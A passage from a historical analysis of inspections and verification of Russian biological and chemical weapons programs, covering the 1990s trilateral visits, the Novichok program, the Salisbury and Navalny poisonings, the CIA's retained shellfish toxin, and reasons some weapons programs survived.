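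The first test was Russia's declaration to the United Nations. In 1991 the members of the Convention had agreed to describe their past offensive and defensive programs on a standard sheet called Form F. Russia's declaration acknowledged offensive work up to March 1992, an important admission after two decades of denials. But the British and Americans found it incomplete, and in September Russia promised them "further clarification". Kelly thought the form asked for too little, because it covers only research and development since 1946. A government can fill it in without saying how much agent its factories could make.

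By then there were also doubts about whether the work had stopped. On 22 August 1992, after a defector gave them new information, the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger of the US State Department jointly protested to Russia. They were mainly concerned about the St. Petersburg institute that Vladimir Pasechnik had directed until 1989.

### The Trilateral Statement

Senior officials of the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992 to deal with the complaint, and published the Trilateral Statement on 14 September. Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its testing facility. It said it had also cut the staff of its military biological programs by 50 percent and their research funding by 30 percent.

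These percentages are hard to interpret. A country that gives up offensive work but keeps defensive work would cut only part of its staff, and outsiders did not know how the staff had been divided between the two. If both figures were accurate, research money per remaining employee rose by about 40 percent. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reported that the Americans saw evidence of dismantling but did not accept everything Russia said.

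In a September 1992 statement, Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of proprietary information. Visitors would have "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping". The statement repeats these words for military sites, but only as matters for a working group to discuss, and visits there would have to be reciprocal.

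The working groups were also supposed to discuss joint defense research, long-term exchanges of scientists and help converting weapons plants. Kelly writes that none of this happened, mainly because the three governments were soon absorbed in arguing about procedures for the military sites.

### How the visits worked

The first step was an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered in response to the August protest. It met at the St. Petersburg institute from 18 to 21 November 1992. Senior Russian academics were supposed to investigate while British and American experts observed, but in practice the experts asked the questions and the Russians watched. The academics concluded that nothing improper was going on. According to VERTIC, the British and American experts were "deeply frustrated" by both the superficial inquiry and the work still under way at the institute.

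The three governments then took until May 1993 to agree on how to protect proprietary information. The hosts had to brief their visitors on current work and provide staff authorized to talk about the past. In return, the visitors accepted limits on recording and sampling, as well as "managed access", which lets a host keep some rooms or papers closed if it can answer the inspectors' questions another way. Kelly concluded that managed access had failed in Russia because it needs a great deal of cooperation. When the host's explanations are not credible, each refusal of access makes the inspectors more suspicious.

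The visiting side had to give 24 hours' notice and formally state its concern. Because travel was so difficult, the visitors often gave notice on a Friday for a Monday visit. Kelly thought the Russian sites had prepared for inspection anyway, since the government ran them and expected visitors.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | British and American | Veterinary virology institute at Pokrov; chemical plant at Berdsk |
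| January 1994 | British and American | Chemical plant at Omutninsk; Obolensk institute, for the second time |
| February 1994 | Russian | Pfizer sites at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island animal disease center, New York |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

At Pokrov and two of the old mobilization plants, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the inspectors found evidence of biological activity since the Convention came into force. They saw large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and much stronger containment than the current work needed. The hardest feature to explain innocently was space for lines that would fill weapons, though the inspectors did not see weapons there. Kelly says that the visits confirmed the intelligence about Soviet violations without producing a "smoking gun".

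The two sides also argued about what counted as a site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that the inspectors wanted to see, and the Pokrov institute was connected to a neighboring establishment, though the Russians denied it. The Russians insisted on legal boundaries and offered access to the neighbors only if the inspectors gave up one of the four visits allowed in each round. An organization could therefore keep inspectors out of the building next door by registering it under another name.

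### Reciprocity and the end of the talks

Gorbachev's original invitation to British and American inspectors had been unconditional, but by late 1990 Soviet officials were asking for return visits. Kelly suspected they needed these partly for domestic reasons, because the directors of secret institutes would accept foreigners more readily if Soviet inspectors were going to America. On the return visit in December 1991, the Soviet team saw derelict filling lines and dilapidated bunkers. The official Soviet position afterwards was that the Americans had a mothballed program.

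On its next turn, Russia visited private companies as well as government laboratories. At Vigo, inspectors found the remains of an American anthrax plant from the 1940s. Plum Island was one of the sites Soviet intelligence had named to Alibek in 1990. Evans Medical in Liverpool had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War, and the Russians suspected it of making anthrax. Evans, advised by two government departments, gave the visitors access and showed that it had done nothing illegal.

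The visits to Pfizer caused much more trouble. The company was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene personally before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits probably did not compromise any commercial interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

Officials met again in London in April 1994 to discuss "Rules of the Road", which would have limited each visit to two days and defined sites narrowly. Both sides would also have had to agree on the objectives of a visit, giving the host a say in what the inspectors looked for. The British and Americans described their own former weapons programs in confidence, but Russia did not reciprocate. It gave a presentation in Moscow that October, which the British and Americans thought fell far short of what they had been promised.

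Russia said that the obligations should be equal, and that the parties should agree on procedures and on the definition of a military biological facility before anyone entered one. It also wanted to discuss facilities that the three countries operated abroad, such as the American armed forces' medical laboratories. These demands had some justification, since inspections under arms control treaties are normally reciprocal and an army has legitimate secrets about its defenses against disease. But the British and Americans were investigating a known violation, and Russia had no comparable evidence against them. Since every definition could lead to another round of talks, the Russian military could avoid inspections for years without openly refusing them.

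Kelly thought that tougher bargaining at the start might have kept the inquiry into Soviet violations from becoming an exchange of visits. But he acknowledged that reciprocity had at least kept the process going, since Russia might otherwise have let nobody in.

The three governments could not resolve the question of facilities abroad. Some former Soviet sites were now in other independent republics, which had not signed the Trilateral Statement. When a member of the British Parliament asked in November 1994 about ending Russian production of biological weapons, the defense minister replied only that the three governments were holding discussions to establish confidence in Russian compliance (Hansard, 1994). The chief negotiators met in London in October 1995 but only added another unresolved issue, the sites that had been active before 1975.

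The last step was a letter in April 1996 from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never answered it. Russia was mainly responsible for the failure, because it would not give a full account of the program or open the military sites. But the Western governments also stopped pressing. They were dealing with other disputes with Russia that seemed easier to settle, and they did not make anything Yeltsin wanted conditional on access to Kirov or Sergiev Posad.

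### The converted sites and the closed ones

Western money opened the civilian institutes more effectively than the Trilateral Statement did. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which Western governments helped to fund, paid former weapons scientists for civilian research. The American Cooperative Threat Reduction program paid for dismantling weapons facilities. Institutes that wanted these grants had to let foreigners see what they were funding, and the Russian economy was so weak that many had little choice.

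The most thorough dismantling took place outside Russia. Kazakhstan let American specialists into the large anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in 1995, and the United States later paid to take it apart. In Russia, workers destroyed some equipment at Obolensk, and Berdsk and Omutninsk switched at least partly to other products. Kelly was unsure how much the inspections had contributed to this, and thought the main reason at Obolensk was economic. If he was right, these changes were not very reassuring, because a plant that switched products for lack of money could switch back once the state had money again.

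The conversion programs also provided limited information. Grant officials could see a laboratory's current work but rarely learned what it had done before 1992. Kelly considered the programs useful for keeping scientists out of weapons work but inadequate as proof of compliance.

The three military institutes belonged to the Ministry of Defense and did not depend on foreign grants. A Russian journalist toured the Sverdlovsk installation in March 1992, but foreign inspectors never did. Kelly described Biopreparat, despite its size, as peripheral to a program centered on the military. The inspectors had therefore seen much of the organization that supported the weapons program but none of the institutes that developed the weapons.

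### The protocol that failed in 2001

Besides the three-country talks, the other route to inspections was a protocol to the Convention. From 1995 to 2001, the Convention's members negotiated a text that would have required declarations from important biological facilities and allowed international visits and investigations. In the *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (1998), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin expressed "strong support" for the work that September. Russia's talks on visits to its own military laboratories had lapsed two years earlier.

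In July 2001 the administration of President George W. Bush rejected the draft protocol. American officials said it would not reliably catch a country that cheated, and could expose defensive research and commercial secrets. Other governments knew the Americans disliked the text. But few expected them to reject the negotiations as well, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002).

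Kelly wrote that the drug industry's reaction to the Russian visits of 1994 contributed to this decision. The industry's objection had merit, because an honest company with two days' notice has little time to protect its trade secrets, while a government that is breaking the treaty has had years to prepare. Short visits can therefore harm the honest host more than the dishonest one. The experience at Evans Medical suggests that a company with good advice can manage the risk, but American firms paid more attention to what had happened at Pfizer.

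The administration also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, American journalists revealed secret US biodefense work that came close to the limits of the Convention. Jenni Rissanen, who reported on the negotiations from Geneva, wrote in the VERTIC yearbook that diplomats told her the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations. The work may well have been legal, but the United States had long criticized Russia for keeping biological work secret and calling it defensive.

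At the review conference that November and December, the United States proposed that members pass criminal laws, agree to extradite offenders and set up voluntary procedures for answering questions. It then called for ending the negotiating group's mandate just before the conference was due to close. The delegates adjourned for a year without a final declaration. Arms Control Wonk's *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* later observed that the United States accused Russia of having an offensive program after blocking a protocol that might have shown whether the accusation was true.

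That criticism is only partly fair, because the protocol probably would not have settled the question. Kelly, who wanted verification to work, judged that no procedure yet devised could show whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. United Nations investigators had far greater powers in Iraq and still faced years of obstruction. But regular declarations and visits would have made some kinds of cheating harder. They would also have given other governments a legal route to ask about the military institutes, which they have had no serious prospect of getting since 2001.

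### What is known about Russia now

Russia says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Some Russian officers have also denied that the Soviet program was ever offensive, which contradicts Russia's 1992 declaration.

In 2022 Russia itself accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American money in those laboratories came from the threat reduction program that had paid to dismantle Soviet weapons sites. After a consultative meeting of the Convention's members ended without agreement that September, Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favor. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

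Russia still accuses Ukraine of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In a briefing on 19 June 2026, Lieutenant General Aleksei Rtishchev, the head of Russia's radiological, chemical and biological defense troops, said that documents released by the American director of national intelligence were further proof. Feshchuk reported the briefing for the state news service Vesti in *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*. The report is evidence of the Russian government's position but not of weapons work in Ukraine.

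The American accusation against Russia is more serious, but the public cannot check most of the evidence for it. The State Department concluded in 2022 that Russia had failed to comply with the Convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), published that April, again listed Russia among the countries of concern. The same report faulted China because nobody had verified that it had dismantled its old program, as The Washington Times (2025) noted, but failing to prove that an old program is gone is a different offense from running a new one.

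It is well established that the Soviet Union broke the Convention, that Russia has never fully explained what happened to the program's people, stocks and equipment, and that it has kept foreign inspectors out of its military institutes. Some suspect that those institutes are now developing weapons, but this has not been established. Kelly reported in 2002 that Western specialists disagreed about whether the program was active, dormant or could no longer be restarted. Very little new information has come out of the institutes since then.

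In October 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of a large expansion at the military institute in Sergiev Posad, which had worked on viruses in Soviet times. Russia had put up about ten new buildings there since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several had heavy ventilation equipment on their roofs and looked like laboratories for the most dangerous microbes. The images show that Russia is investing in the site but not why, since vaccine research on such viruses needs the same protection as weapons work.

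In the fall of 2026, an employee of a plague research center in Siberia died. Russian officials gave conflicting accounts of the death, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reports that the US State Department formally asked Moscow for more information. The US also complained that Russia's silence went against its international health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), but did not accuse Russia of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Plague occurs naturally in parts of Russia, and a laboratory that studies it can have a fatal accident without doing any weapons work. But because the Soviet anti-plague institutes also served the weapons program, Russia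 invites suspicion when it withholds details about such a death.

### Trump's proposal and the working group

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) pointed out that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, was more hopeful and argued that the members should stop analyzing the details and use the political opening.

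Software could probably help by comparing countries' declarations with satellite images, scientific papers and trade records, and picking out discrepancies for people to investigate. But the inspectors of the 1990s already had good intelligence about where to look. They lacked permission to enter the military sites, which software can't provide.

Fourteen months later the proposal had not become a system. The members have instead continued with a working group on strengthening the Convention, which covers seven areas, including compliance and verification, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's August 2026 session, after which only five negotiating days remained. Delegates made progress on a body to follow developments in science and technology. They were still far apart on trade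 in biological materials and equipment. Some governments wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons program.

The group began its last week of talks in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged it to reach consensus and warned that AI was making the destructive uses of biology more accessible. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that the delegates were still discussing "a path towards" stronger compliance and verification. The review conference would then have to approve any recommendations by consensus, which Russia, like every other member, can block.

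## The nerve agent program that continued beside the chemical weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has had them since it came into force in April 1997. Its members declare their weapons, destroy them in front of international inspectors and open parts of their chemical industry to visits. Russia joined that November and by 2017 had destroyed everything it declared, almost 40,000 metric tons of chemical agents. But it never declared the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret since the 1970s. (Nerve agents are poisons that disrupt the body's control of functions such as breathing.) Five months after Russia finished destroying what it had declared, attackers used a Novichok in an English city.

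### Work that outlasted the pledges

The program, code-named Foliant, was based at a state research institute for organic chemistry in Moscow. The institute's chemists reportedly made many versions of the new agents up to 1990, according to a British public inquiry's *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025). Only a few reached acceptance testing, the last step before the armed forces could adopt them.

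Gorbachev announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. In 1989 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons, and in June 1990 Gorbachev and Bush signed an agreement to destroy most of their stocks. Research on the new agents continued. A promise to stop production did not strictly cover research, but scientists who later went public said production had not stopped either.

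Waller, in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, writes that the 1989 accord required each side to list the compounds it was developing, with their quantities and locations. By December 1993 Russia had not supplied this information. Anatoly Kuntsevich, the general whom Yeltsin had put in charge of disarmament, was responsible for supplying it. In 1991 Gorbachev had personally given Kuntsevich and his colleagues the Lenin Prize for the new agents, which suggests that Gorbachev knew about the project, though perhaps not in detail. Waller was campaigning for the scientists who exposed the program, and he took much of his account from them and from Russian newspapers.

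Managers at the Moscow institute hoped to win the prize in 1987 and pressed their staff to skip safety precautions. A leak in a test chamber poisoned a chemist named Andrei Zheleznyakov. The KGB made his doctors sign a secrecy pledge and told them that he had eaten a bad sausage, an excuse much like the tainted meat story at Sverdlovsk. The program stopped for a year and then resumed. Zheleznyakov received a disability pension on condition that he say nothing. He spoke out in late 1992 and died the following July.

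### The prosecution of Vil Mirzayanov

Zheleznyakov spoke out to support Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the institute since 1965. In his last job there, Mirzayanov ran the department that protected it from foreign technical intelligence, so he knew what the institute was trying to hide. He left in early 1992, around the time Yeltsin promised to halt the production of chemical weapons. That September, he and Lev Fyodorov, a chemist worried about pollution in Moscow, described the program in the weekly *Moscow News*. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), they said the work had still been under way that spring.

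Security officers arrested both men in October. They released Fyodorov the same day but held Mirzayanov for 11 days in Lefortovo, the old KGB prison. Prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets, although chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets when he published his article. An article in the Congressional Record (1994) suggested that the government had left them off the list to avoid advertising that it had them. In March 1993 the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a secret decree that made the disclosure a crime retroactively.

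The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994, days before President Clinton was due in Moscow. The US State Department had asked several times for international observers to attend, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*. The Russian constitution barred prosecutions under secret laws, so Mirzayanov refused to take part, and the court jailed him again. The government dropped all charges within weeks. The Moscow Times reported that a district court then ordered the prosecutor's office and the institute to pay him a total of 30 million rubles, about $15,000. A higher court overturned the award a month later.

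The case did more to confirm Mirzayanov's story than to discredit it, since a court could hardly convict him of revealing a secret that did not exist. Joshua Lederberg, who in 1986 had believed the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, urged Russia to drop the prosecution, saying that outsiders would otherwise have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth. Some of Mirzayanov's other claims have less support. He said that field tests continued into 1992, after Yeltsin's promise, and that the generals wanted to spend American disarmament money on new weapons. Zheleznyakov feared the same misuse of the money, but Waller offers no evidence that it happened.

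Vladimir Uglev, one of the program's leading designers, came forward in early 1993, just after Russia signed the Convention. He worked at Shikhany, a closed military town on the Volga, and his seat on a local council gave him immunity from prosecution. Uglev proposed that Russia announce the new agents and put them under international control. Instead, the Security Ministry opened a criminal investigation of him.

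### What the inspectors were entitled to see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the Biological Weapons Convention, bans weapons by purpose rather than by name, so a stock of Novichok meant for killing people was illegal from the day Russia joined.

The inspection system covers much less than the ban. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the weapons that a member declares and watches their destruction. It also routinely inspects facilities that handle chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules. Russia did not declare the Novichoks, and the negotiators had not put them on the schedules. OPCW inspectors could therefore spend fifteen years watching Russia destroy old munitions without any occasion to visit a laboratory that made Novichoks.

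The Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. No government demanded one in Russia in the two decades before the Salisbury attack, even though Mirzayanov's account had been public since 1992. Governments had practical reasons to hold back, since the accuser would have had to name the right building and a search that found nothing would have helped Russia. But the inspectors could not start such an inspection themselves, so governments were more to blame than the inspection system for the lack of one.

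### The end of the declared stock

Russia was slow to begin destroying the chemical weapons it had declared. Kuntsevich had first said he needed $600 million from abroad, and later $1 billion. According to Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons*, the government adopted a destruction program in 1996 but did not open the first plant, at Gorny near Saratov, until 2002. It eventually used seven plants, with help from other members of the Convention. The last deadline the treaty allowed was April 2012, and Russia finished five years after that. The United States also missed it and finished in 2023.

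On 27 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin gave the order by video link to destroy the last munition, at Kizner in the Udmurt Republic. Russia had destroyed 39,967 metric tons of agent, not counting the weight of the munitions. An article by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reprinted in Modern Diplomacy (2017), noted that the accords of 1989 and 1990 had helped to shape the procedures for declaring and verifying these stocks. By the OPCW's (2017) count, its members had now destroyed 96.3 percent of all declared chemical weapons.

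That day, the organization's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, announced the destruction of all the chemical weapons "possessed by the Russian Federation", according to the OPCW. His deputy, Rao (2017), in *Ceremony marking the closure of Kizner Chemical Weapons Destruction Facility*, spoke the same day of the stockpiles "declared by" Russia. Rao's wording was more accurate, because the inspectors could vouch only for declared stockpiles.

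### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the center of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had been convicted of treason in Russia and had come to Britain in a prisoner exchange in 2010. Someone had put a Novichok on the handle of his front door. Both Skripals survived, as did a police officer poisoned at the house. Nearly four months later, in the nearby town of Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed Novichok on her wrists from what looked like a perfume bottle. Her partner had probably found it where the attackers had left it. She died on 8 July.

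Britain asked the OPCW for help within days of the first attack. An OPCW team took its own samples from the patients and the contaminated sites, and laboratories in other countries confirmed the findings of the British defense laboratory at Porton Down. After Sturgess's death, a second team found the same type of Novichok in the bottle. Without these tests, other governments would have had to rely on results from the accuser's own laboratory.

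The OPCW identified the poison but did not say who had made it. Hughes concluded that Russia had, partly because the Novichok was so pure that a laboratory without a state's resources would have had great difficulty producing it. He was also "sure" (his term for findings beyond reasonable doubt) that Russia had made an incomplete declaration and had possessed Novichoks from 1997 until at least 2018. The British national security adviser had told NATO in a letter that Russia was still making and stockpiling small quantities in the 2000s. Some of the evidence remains secret, so the public cannot check all of it, but the scientists' disclosures and the OPCW's tests make a strong case without it. *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says* (Holden, 2025) reports that the inquiry also concluded that Putin must have ordered the attack on Skripal.

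In the spring of 2018, Russia's Foreign Ministry stated several times that Novichok did not exist, according to the investigative outlet Proekt. Mikhail Babich, a presidential envoy, said that no chemical weapons by that name had ever been at Shikhany. Neither the ministry nor Babich explained what secret Mirzayanov had gone to prison for revealing.

### New lists and an unlisted poison

The Convention's members responded to Salisbury by amending the lists. They agreed by consensus, which means Russia did not object, and the new lists took effect on 7 June 2020. McLeish's *Use of novichok agents* explains that the additions include two large families of Novichoks and one further Novichok. A country that makes any of them, even in a single small facility for protective research, must now describe the facility to the OPCW and accept inspections.

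On 20 August, less than eleven weeks later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia to Moscow. Doctors in Omsk said he had a metabolic disorder. After his family moved him to Berlin, a German laboratory found a Novichok in his samples, and French and Swedish laboratories confirmed the finding. The OPCW's tests showed that the poison resembled some of the newly listed agents but was not itself listed.

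The agent's absence from the list shows the weakness of a system that depends on naming chemicals, because chemists can make a variant that nobody has listed. Using the agent as a weapon was still illegal under the general ban, but a laboratory holding it had no listed chemical to report. Its absence does not prove that the poisoners chose it to get around the amendment, since they may have used what they had.

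Russian investigators said they had found no sign of a deliberate crime, and Russian doctors said their tests had not detected this kind of poison. In October Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts to work with its own. The two sides exchanged letters about the terms until 16 December, when Russia said it did not want the visit to go ahead.

Journalists meanwhile found out more about the laboratories than the inspectors could. Bellingcat, an investigative group, reported in October 2020 that a military medicine institute in St. Petersburg and a research center called Signal had led the Novichok work since 2010. In December Bellingcat and its partners identified members of a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had followed Navalny around the country. Navalny posed as an official and telephoned one of them, who discussed the operation and the treatment of Navalny's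 clothes afterward. The FSB called the conversation a provocation staged with foreign help.

### The accusations of 2026

Navalny died in an Arctic prison colony in February 2024, and Russia attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and that it had very probably killed him. Their *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), accused Russia of violating both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, since both cover toxins. It also expressed concern that Russia "did not destroy all of its chemical weapons". The statement gives the governments' conclusions without the laboratory data.

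Britain imposed sanctions on Signal, another Russian institute and seven people in July, according to ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons used on Navalny* (2026). On 24 November Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. The next day Azar Dzhioev, Russia's deputy representative to the OPCW, said that the countries accusing Russia had no convincing evidence and were manipulating the facts, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

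### Small quantities and large stocks

The inspectors oversaw the destruction of a chemical stock large enough to fight a war with, while nobody outside Russia can say what became of the biological stocks. Inspection deserves much of the credit for this difference, along with the foreign money that helped pay for the destruction plants.

As far as the public evidence shows, the undeclared agents that have come to light are small amounts suited to assassination. A few bottles require only a laboratory that also does legitimate work, not the depots, guards and special destruction plants needed for tens of thousands of tons of munitions. The world learned of the Novichoks from chemists who risked prison, not from routine inspections, and the OPCW's scientists confirmed their use only after people had been poisoned.

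## Why some programs ended and others survived

In the last years of the Soviet Union, its leaders gave up missiles, tanks and a radar that powerful institutions had wanted. The biological weapons and Novichok programs had fewer backers but lasted longer. The table compares these five programs with the American biological weapons program, which President Nixon ended in 1969.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Intermediate-range missiles | Tanks and troops | Soviet biological program | Novichok program | American biological program |
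|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility to outsiders | High: satellites photographed it | High: large weapons at known bases | High | Low: sites passed for civilian or defensive | Low: a few laboratories | High: the government acknowledged it |
| People who knew | Officials in several agencies | The armed forces and industry | Everyone | Up to 65,000 staff, but few officially knew the purpose | Unknown | The public, except for the CIA's share |
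| Civilian cover | Satellite tracking | None | None | Vaccines, drugs and farming | Chemical research | None |
| Could leaders trade it openly? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because it officially did not exist | No, for the same reason | Yes, but Nixon gave it up without a trade |
| What leaders wanted in return | A strategic arms treaty and limits on missile defense | Removal of the Pershing II | Money for reform and trust abroad | Western loans and treaties, which did not depend on ending it | A place in the chemical weapons treaty, which Russia got anyway | Nothing directly |
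| Cost of admission | Embarrassment | None | None | Exposure of years of false declarations | Exposure of a false declaration and, after 2018, blame for a poisoning | None |
| Outcome | Demolished | Destroyed by 1991 | Cut, after some evasion | Outlasted Gorbachev; Yeltsin banned it in 1992 | Outlasted the treaty | Ended, except for a toxin the CIA kept |

Russia's declared chemical weapons can be grouped with the missiles. Inspectors could count them, other countries helped pay to destroy them, and by 2017 they were gone. The Novichoks came from the same military establishment and fell under the same treaty, so neither the country nor the type of weapon explains why they survived.

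### The American program and the CIA's toxin

Nixon ended the US biological weapons program just as 25 years of work had succeeded, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Time's *Defense* reports that the Pentagon had insisted it needed chemical and biological weapons to match the Soviet Union. On 25 November 1969 Nixon rejected that argument for biological weapons, renounced them even for retaliation and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, which took about three years. Research on defenses continued.

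The National Security Council, where the president meets his diplomatic, military and intelligence advisers, had considered the policy first. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) dropped the term "chemical and biological warfare" and told agencies to treat the two subjects separately. Separating them probably made the decision easier for the generals to accept, because Nixon let them keep lethal chemical weapons for retaliation. The memorandum went to the secretaries of state and defense, the director of the CIA, and the heads of the arms control and science offices. In Moscow two years later, diplomats were not cleared to know about the program their government was expanding.

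Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. Toxins are poisons made by living things but are not alive themselves, and a CIA official used this distinction to keep some.

The CIA had worked since 1952 with a small division of the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which developed poisons for covert operations and held a stock for the agency. In testimony published in *Intelligence Activities* (1976), CIA director William Colby told the Church Committee, a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies, in 1975 that only two or three CIA officers at any time had clearance for the project. He said he knew of one operational use of its shellfish toxin. In 1960 the U-2 pilot Gary Powers carried some over the Soviet Union in a suicide device hidden in a silver dollar, but did not use it.

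Nathan Gordon, who headed the CIA's chemistry branch, went to Fort Detrick in February 1970 and ended the project. Some days later the Army's project officer called to ask whether the CIA wanted its five grams of shellfish toxin before the Army destroyed the stock. Gordon consulted two colleagues and accepted. The Army sent the five grams along with slightly more than five grams of its own, but Gordon said he didn't learn about the additional toxin until 1975. His staff put the containers in a freezer in a locked storeroom in Washington, and he told none of his superiors.

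In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*, Gordon said that the toxin had taken years of costly research, and that he and his colleagues regarded it as a chemical that the order on biological weapons did not cover. The second argument was weak because Nixon's February announcement, which Gordon cited as proof that toxins are chemicals, banned toxins. Gordon also said that nobody had ordered him to destroy the CIA's stock, but Richard Helms, who directed the CIA in 1970, and one of his deputies remembered clear instructions to do so.

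Colby had repeatedly told his staff to report any past activity that might now look questionable, and in April 1975 an officer from outside the project mentioned the Fort Detrick connection. On 20 May a search of the storeroom found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. The CIA immediately told the White House and the chairmen of its congressional oversight committees, and within four months senators were questioning Gordon in public. Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Intelligence*. The storeroom also held other poisons, which officials considered exempt from Nixon's order because they were not meant as general weapons of war.

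The Biological Weapons Convention had come into force that March and gave its members until December to destroy such stocks, so the United States had not yet missed the treaty's deadline. But the people keeping the toxin had ignored a presidential ban for five years. The amount was trivial compared with anything the Soviet Union had, but the episode is good evidence that this kind of evasion does not require a Soviet system. A middle-ranking official did not want to waste something expensive, so he read the order narrowly and kept quiet. In Washington, however, a later director asked his staff for the truth and got some of it, and senators could then question the people responsible.

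### Industrial and bureaucratic interest

The strength of a program's lobby does not explain whether it survived. The Soviet Union gave up missiles and tanks but kept Biopreparat. The missile builders had their own ministry and long experience of persuading the state to buy weapons it did not need, while biological weapons had no ministry and many officers doubted that they were useful. In the United States, the Pentagon argued in 1969 for keeping its biological weapons program and lost, although the program was working well.

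Part of the explanation may be that the missile industry had less to lose. The 1987 treaty banned some of its products, but its factories could make others, while a real end to biological weapons would have removed the main reason for Biopreparat's existence. An organization probably fights harder for its survival than for one product. But Biopreparat also made ordinary medicines and still had money to spare in 1990, so its managers had an alternative to weapons work. The American weapons scientists at Fort Detrick also stood to lose their whole program, and they could not save it.

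Self-interest explains how people resisted ending these programs much better than whether they succeeded. Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defense repeatedly won extensions for destroying the biological stocks. The Soviet high command moved three army divisions into the navy, and Gordon accepted the toxin. These maneuvers worked longest where no outsider could check. The naval transfers, however, appeared in the Soviet Union's own treaty data, and Moscow had to compensate for them within months.

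### Fear of the rival

In 1971 Soviet officers had some reason to believe in a hidden American biological program, partly because American agencies were feeding them false evidence of one. Fear may therefore help explain why they wanted to expand their own program. It explains the program's survival into the 1990s much less well, because by 1990 Soviet intelligence had looked for an American program and found no evidence of one.

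The American decision is a harder test for this explanation. In 1969 the Pentagon correctly said that the Soviet Union could wage biological war. Nixon gave up the American biological weapons anyway, and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet leaders had nuclear weapons too, so even a real American biological program would not have forced them to keep theirs.

Soviet generals accepted the 1987 missile treaty largely because it removed the Pershing II, which they feared. No similar exchange was possible for biological weapons, because the United States had already destroyed its own. That does not justify keeping germ weapons to bargain with, since Soviet leaders approved the expansion of their program while they were negotiating the ban, and an active American program would have given them a better excuse.

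### Secrecy inside the government

Gorbachev's subordinates misled him about the biological program, and Yeltsin relied on its former managers to tell him that it was over. The two leaders' ignorance explains some of the delay in ending the program, but not the nineteen months between May 1990, when Zaikov told Gorbachev in a letter that the weapons existed, and Gorbachev's resignation.

Secrecy seems to have helped the biological weapons program largely by keeping its critics out of the discussion. When Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka missile, he left the chief of the General Staff out of the meeting. On biological weapons, the program's managers kept the diplomats out. In both cases, the people who controlled access to the discussion got most of what they wanted.

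### How many people can keep a secret

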